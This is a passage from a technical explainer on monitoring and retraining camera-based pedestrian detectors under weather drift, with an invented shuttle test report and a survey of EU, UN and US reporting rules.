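| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
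|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule was clearly better for abrupt and gradual drift. The threshold's lead for recurring drift could be due to chance. But if a new model takes 520 steps to train and install and the schedule calls for one every 500, the system skips every second retraining.

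The error threshold did badly partly because it was too close to the normal error rate. It triggered a retraining when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%, while the normal rate was about 23.8%. The error rate over 200 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. With a short delay before deployment, this policy used up its retrainings before the drift began. A longer window or a higher threshold would have reduced the number of unnecessary retrainings.

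Dasari also assumed that correct answers arrive immediately. Under that assumption, a linear model that learned from every case did about as well without any retraining. Vehicle fleets can't rely on immediate answers, because few of their images are ever labeled.

In the study's fraud data, 190 of 428 input features had changed significantly, but the model's accuracy didn't fall consistently, so retraining because the inputs had changed would have brought little benefit. Fraud was also so rare that the error stream was very volatile, and ADWIN used up all its permitted retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

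Other comparisons are more favourable to alarms. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an alarm-driven system did not beat periodic retraining by the rule the researchers had set in advance. But it never retrained on streams without drift, while the periodic system retrained three times. When the researchers added a realistic cost for retraining, the alarm-driven system was no longer detectably more expensive on any type of stream. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) reports that retraining a network traffic classifier after alarms greatly improved it compared with never retraining, and that the benefit of one retraining sometimes lasted for months. However, ordinary weekends almost reached the alarm threshold, and seasons cause the same difficulty.

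Retraining on a schedule is a reasonable default for a model without continuous learning, with alarms to catch sudden problems between retrainings. Weather makes part of the schedule easy to plan. A fleet operator can retrain its model in early autumn on images from all previous winters instead of waiting for the first snow to trigger an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

If the alarm suggests an immediate danger, the operator should restrict use of the affected cars before looking for the cause. Otherwise, the data pipeline is the best place to start, because the checks take little effort and many alarms are false. Engineers can look for missing frames, a changed image size, new exposure settings or a software update on the day of the alarm. For instance, an update that swaps the red and blue channels is a real-life case of the benchmark's feature permutation. Retraining on the faulty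 images would teach the model the wrong colours, and it might fail once someone repaired the software.

If the pipeline works, the next step is to compare results by car, camera, place, weather and time of day to find which conditions are affected. A problem in four cars out of 500 suggests dirty or damaged lenses, while a problem in every car when it rains suggests that the model handles rain poorly. More frequent bad weather can also raise the overall miss rate, even if the model works as well as before in each condition.

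*What Changed?* (2026) describes a drift detector that helps with this diagnosis by reporting whether a drift is real or virtual. Delaying the labels by 1,000 cases delayed the detection of real drift by exactly 1,000 cases but didn't affect the detection of virtual drift. If both kinds are strong at once, the detector reports only real drift, so engineers should still look at the images.

A labelled sample then shows whether the change does any harm. To compare an old error rate p₁ with a new one p₂, the number of independent cases needed in each group is about

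n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 stands for a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 labelled cases per group. A rise to 20% takes only about 200, but a rise to 12% takes more than 3,800. Even with 680 cases per group, the test would miss a true rise to 15% one time in five, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the model is fine.

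Images from the same scene provide less information than this formula assumes. With 20 pedestrians per scene and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, as in the earlier example, it takes about 4,600 pedestrians in 230 scenes to provide as much information as 680 independent cases. The sample should also come from the affected condition, because a random sample of all images would contain few examples of a rare condition. Annotators have to mark every object themselves, because checking only the model's boxes would overlook the objects it failed to detect.

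The right response depends on what the sample shows.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Faulty data or a damaged lens | repair the fault and keep the model |
| Boxes in the right places, but with lower scores | lower the operating threshold and check the false detections |
| Visible objects without usable boxes | label more images of this condition and retrain |
| Objects that the camera can't see | restrict use or rely on another sensor |
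| Same miss rate in each condition, but more bad weather | check whether the total number of misses is still acceptable |
| No sign of harm | keep the model and review the alarm settings |

Retraining too soon after a drift can produce a poor model, because there may be too few new examples. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data have arrived. On motion-capture data, one type of model had an average squared error of 7.7 with this test, compared with 9.5 to 12.6 when it used a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 cases. For a fleet, the new examples should come from many separate drives, some of which should be kept out of training and used to test the new model.

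After retraining, testers need to repeat the tests for every condition, including those that caused no alarm. Suppose 80% of objects appear in clear weather and 1% in fog. If retraining cuts the miss rate in fog from 40% to 20% but raises it in clear weather from 4% to 5%, the total miss rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. The loss in clear weather is easy to overlook because detecting it with two separate samples takes about 6,700 independent objects in each. Running the old and new models on the same images usually requires fewer objects.

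The new model also needs its own operating thresholds and a new baseline for the drift detector. If the old model missed 10% of objects and the new one misses 6%, an alarm still set at 12% would not go off until the new model's miss rate had doubled.

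## Reporting the tests and the monitoring

Buyers, regulators and passengers usually know a weather test only from its report. If the report leaves out how heavy the rain was or how many scenes the testers used, nobody can work out those details from a percentage.

### What a test report has to contain

A test report should first identify exactly what was tested, including the model version, the operating threshold, the camera and the software that prepares the images, since a new exposure setting can change the results of an unchanged model. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, recommends putting the same header on every piece of evidence, with the version, the date, who ran the test, the method, the findings, the decision that followed, the next review date and who accepted the remaining risk.

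The report should then state the operational design domain and give the severity of each tested condition in physical units. It should identify the source of the images and report results for synthetic and real weather separately. It should confirm that none of the scenes were used to train the model or set its threshold.

Readers need the number of scenes and objects for every condition and class. The main results are the miss rate and the false detections at the operating threshold, with an uncertainty interval for each miss rate. The report should name the worst combination of condition and class even if it is rare.

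Testers easily forget to list the conditions they did not test. If a report has no row for snow, readers can't tell whether the system did badly in snow or never encountered it. Testers can avoid this by marking each factor in their original plan as tested or untested.

The report should state when the team set the pass limit, so that readers can check that this happened before the results came in. It should also state how many versions the team tried on the same scenes. Suppose eight versions all have a true miss rate of 10%, and chance moves each measured rate independently by about 2 percentage points. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 7%, and a team that reports only that version will make it look better than it is.

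### A model test report

The invented report below is for the camera of a small driverless shuttle, which also carries lidar.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | pedestrian and cyclist detection, version 4.2, front camera, operating threshold 0.35 |
| Stated domain | urban roads up to 50 km/h; daylight or street lighting; rain up to 10 mm/h; visibility of at least 150 m; no snow |
| Data | own recordings on the same streets in all conditions, over two winters; no synthetic images; no scene used in training or to set the threshold |
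| Measurement of weather | rain gauge and visibility meter on the vehicle |
| Definition of a miss | no matching box above the threshold when the shuttle is 45 m away, its stopping distance on a wet road |
| Pass limit | upper end of the 95% interval at most 15%, for each class in each condition; set on 3 March, seven weeks before the first run |
| Versions tried on these scenes | one |
| Untested inside the domain | rain below 2.5 mm/h, fog at night, low sun, dirty lens |
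| Untested outside the domain | snow, heavier rain, denser fog, unlit roads |

The results give the number of people missed, the miss rate and its 95% interval.

| Condition | Scenes | Pedestrians missed | Cyclists missed | False detections per 100 images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 200 | 40 of 1,000: 4% (3–6%) | 10 of 200: 5% (3–9%) | 2 | pass |
| Rain by day, 2.5–10 mm/h | 120 | 48 of 600: 8% (5–12%) | 8 of 120: 7% (3–13%) | 5 | pass |
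| Fog by day, visibility 150–300 m | 60 | 36 of 300: 12% (8–19%) | 3 of 20: 15% (5–36%) | 4 | not shown |
| Dry night, street lighting | 120 | 60 of 600: 10% (7–14%) | 9 of 120: 8% (4–14%) | 6 | pass |
| Rain at night, 2.5–10 mm/h | 40 | 50 of 200: 25% (17–35%) | 5 of 12: 42% (19–68%) | 15 | **fail** |

The intervals for pedestrians assume a correlation of 0.3 between people in the same scene. No scene contains more than one cyclist.

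In fog, the measured miss rate for pedestrians is 12%, which is below 15%, but the true rate could be as high as 19%. "Not shown" is more accurate than "fail", because more data might show that the system is good enough. If the measured rate stayed the same, the team would need about 240 foggy scenes, four times as many as it has, to bring the upper end of the range down to 15%. It would also need a larger sample for cyclists.

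The report should also include the decision. In this example, the operator removes rain at night and any visibility below 300 m from the domain before release. It also schedules tests with low sun and a dirty lens, since the shuttle will encounter both within its domain. Until those tests are done, the report has to name the person who accepted the risk of operating without them.

### Rewriting "keeps 75% of its performance in bad weather"

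This sentence doesn't define performance or bad weather. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, a system that finds 96% in clear weather and keeps 75% of its performance in bad weather then finds 72%. "Keeps 75%" makes the system sound fairly robust, although its miss rate has risen sevenfold, from 4% to 28%.

The figure could also come from an index based on mAP50, as it does for YOLO11m in the 2026 study by Mahin and colleagues. An accurate version for that model would be:

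YOLO11m, trained on clear daytime images from American roads, scored an mAP50 of 0.68 on similar images. On images from Switzerland, it scored 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in rain, 0.52 in snow and 0.32 at night. These results come from one training run, and the change of country and camera may explain part of the differences. The night images contain only 22 trucks.

This is longer, but a reader can see that night is the main problem and that the fog result needs checking. A shuttle operator would still need miss rates at the operating threshold, as in the model report. A short public statement about the shuttle could read:

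> At 45 m, the camera misses 4% of pedestrians on clear days, 8% in moderate rain by day and 25% in the same rain at night. The shuttle does not operate in rain at night. We have not tested it in snow.

The shuttle's results could also be reported misleadingly. Its camera finds 96% of pedestrians on clear days and an average of 86% across the four difficult conditions. Saying that it "keeps 90% of its performance" would be arithmetically correct, but would leave out that the camera misses one pedestrian in four in the worst condition.

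### Reporting the monitoring

A monitoring report covers a period after release. Its readers need to know what the operator compared the new data with, which signals the operator watched, how long correct answers took to arrive, and how often the alarms go off without cause. The report then lists every alarm and the operator's response. The shuttle example continues here, now with a fleet of 200.

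| Item | Entry for October to December |
|---|---|
| Model | version 4.2, unchanged |
| Reference period | the previous twelve months, compared in matching weather |
| Signals | image brightness and sharpness, boxes per image, miss rate in a random labelled sample |
| Label delay | 21 days |
| False alarm rate | 0.5 per quarter, from two alarms without a cause in the reference year |
| Change in exposure | 20% of pedestrians encountered by day were in rain, up from 10% |
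| Alarm on 14 October | blurred images in rain on four shuttles; worn wipers; replaced |
| Alarm on 9 November | darker images on all shuttles; new exposure setting; reversed |
| Alarm on 2 December | fewer boxes per image; labelled sample showed no rise in misses; no action |
| Problems found without an alarm | one cyclist missed under a dark bridge; images added to the next training set |
| Exits from the domain | rain began on 31 night trips; 29 shuttles stopped in time, two stopped late |

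How to interpret the alarms depends on the drift detector's false alarm rate. With an expected 0.5 false alarms per quarter, three or more would occur in only about 1% of quarters, so at least one of the three alarms probably had a real cause. If the detector averaged three false alarms per quarter, three or more would occur in over half of all quarters.

Because of label delay, a report written on 31 December can include correct answers only for images taken up to 10 December, and it should give that date. Otherwise, readers may assume that the miss rate covers the holidays, when the weather and traffic could be quite different.

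The exposure row triggered no alarm, but it shows that more pedestrians appear in rain. At the miss rates from the test, this raises the share of pedestrians missed by day from 4.4% to 4.8%.

A list of alarms also leaves out any drift the detector missed, so the report needs to include failures found in other ways, such as through complaints, crashes and staff observations. If an operator reports no alarms and no such failures, its system may be stable, or the operator may not have looked for problems.

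### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and safety components of certain products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. EU AI Regulation Decoded notes that one evaluation before release does not satisfy this. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. A provider that knows its camera performs badly in fog would have to disclose this, but neither article requires a table of results by weather condition.

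According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, once a system is released, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The data must allow them to check whether the system still meets the requirements, including those on robustness. The article doesn't mention weather or drift, and it sets no false alarm rate or maximum label delay. The European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

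Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is not among the postponed provisions, but it has little practical effect before those dates because the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed.

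The Act also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the date that applies to them, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New units of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design remains unchanged. A private lender's credit model from 2026 could therefore stay outside the duties for as long as nobody redesigns it, even though a model that nobody updates is the most likely to become outdated.

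The Act has only a limited effect on cars. Motor vehicles need type approval, which is an authority's approval of a model before it goes on sale, and Section B of Annex I lists the laws on this. For products covered by those laws, only the rules on classification and road testing and the Act's closing articles apply in full, so Articles 15 and 72 do not apply directly. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 15 but not Article 72.

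Machinery is now in Section B too, but with stronger safeguards, because the Commission's rules for machinery must reflect the relevant requirements of both articles by 2 August 2028. A driverless loader in a quarry could then have a monitoring duty based on Article 72, while any such duty for a driverless car would have to come from vehicle law.

The new Article 60a, on road testing, lets member states allow tests of such products in real conditions before approval. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a test plan agreed with the competent authority. The tests can check whether a system meets Article 15, but Article 60a doesn't specify any weather conditions.

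### The UN rules on automated driving

International vehicle rules will probably matter more for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. The forum voted twice because the rules belong to two international agreements with different members.

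The first vote produced a UN Regulation, which the GlobalAutoRegs database lists as number 185. Countries that apply it will accept each other's approvals. As of October 2026, it has been adopted but is not yet in force. A UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, it will not bind countries that have declared their disagreement or their intention not to apply it when it enters into force.

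The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement. The second vote produced a Global Technical Regulation, under which countries don't have to recognize each other's approvals. Countries that vote for such a regulation commit to considering it in their own rule-making, so it has no direct effect on a manufacturer in the United States.

Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The law firm notes that the January draft set no single performance metric. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers' other main duties under the Global Technical Regulation are to have a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitor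 and report on it after release.

This approach has an advantage for weather because a safety case can be adapted to the domain that the manufacturer claims, whereas no fixed test could cover every mixture of rain, darkness and dirt. If the domain includes fog, the manufacturer should need evidence about fog. But one company might provide miss rates at four visibilities and another a few successful drives, and much would depend on the authority's judgement. Guidance on suitable evidence was still in draft in the spring. A refined version was expected to go to the responsible working party in mid-September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

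### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, requires the companies it names to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The report form records the weather, the light and the state of the road surface.

These reports can't show how well a system works in rain. They cover only crashes, so they leave out cases where the system fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way. They also don't include the distance driven in each kind of weather. Suppose a company reports 40 crashes in clear weather and 10 in rain. The crash rate in rain was almost five times the rate in clear weather if 5% of the company's miles were in rain, but lower than the rate in clear weather if 30% were.

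| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Results by weather condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | applies from December 2027 or August 2028; not directly to type-approved vehicles | not required |
| AI Act, Article 72 | little practical effect before the same dates; not directly for type-approved vehicles | not required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | adopted; expected in force in January 2027 | no single metric; depends on the domain and the safety case |
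| US Standing General Order | last major amendment in June 2025 | weather at each reported crash, but no test results or rates |

### What the public sees and what regulators receive

Regulators can obtain far more than developers publish. The public accounts from Waymo and Tesla described earlier give no miss rates for any kind of weather, but NHTSA has asked Tesla for alert timings and the tests behind specific claims. Most of that case file is redacted or subject to redaction requests, so the public learns mainly what NHTSA chooses to summarise.

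The AI Act similarly requires accuracy figures in the instructions for use, where customers can read them, and the monitoring plan in the technical documentation, which is meant for authorities and the bodies that certify products. A company that buys a component may also get more information than the public. The 2026 changes require some original providers to disclose their system's known limitations and failure modes to a company that turns it into a high-risk system.

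Companies usually justify confidentiality by the need to protect business secrets, and the law partly accepts this. The EU's AI Office must take confidential information into account when it publishes decisions about systems it supervises. In American crash reports, companies have been able to ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. These are among the most useful details for investigating a failure in bad weather.

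Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Source code and training methods are valuable to competitors, and street recordings show people who never agreed to appear in them. Detailed failure cases could help someone deceive a camera. These reasons apply much less to a table of miss rates by condition, which contains no code or images and would help customers decide when not to use the system.

A more practical obstacle is that a company that discloses a weakness can look worse than one that doesn't. The shuttle operator's 25% miss rate in rain at night would attract bad press, even though the operator found the problem and stopped driving in those conditions. A competitor with the same weakness could publish only an average. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every manufacturer to publish the same short table for the conditions in its stated domain.
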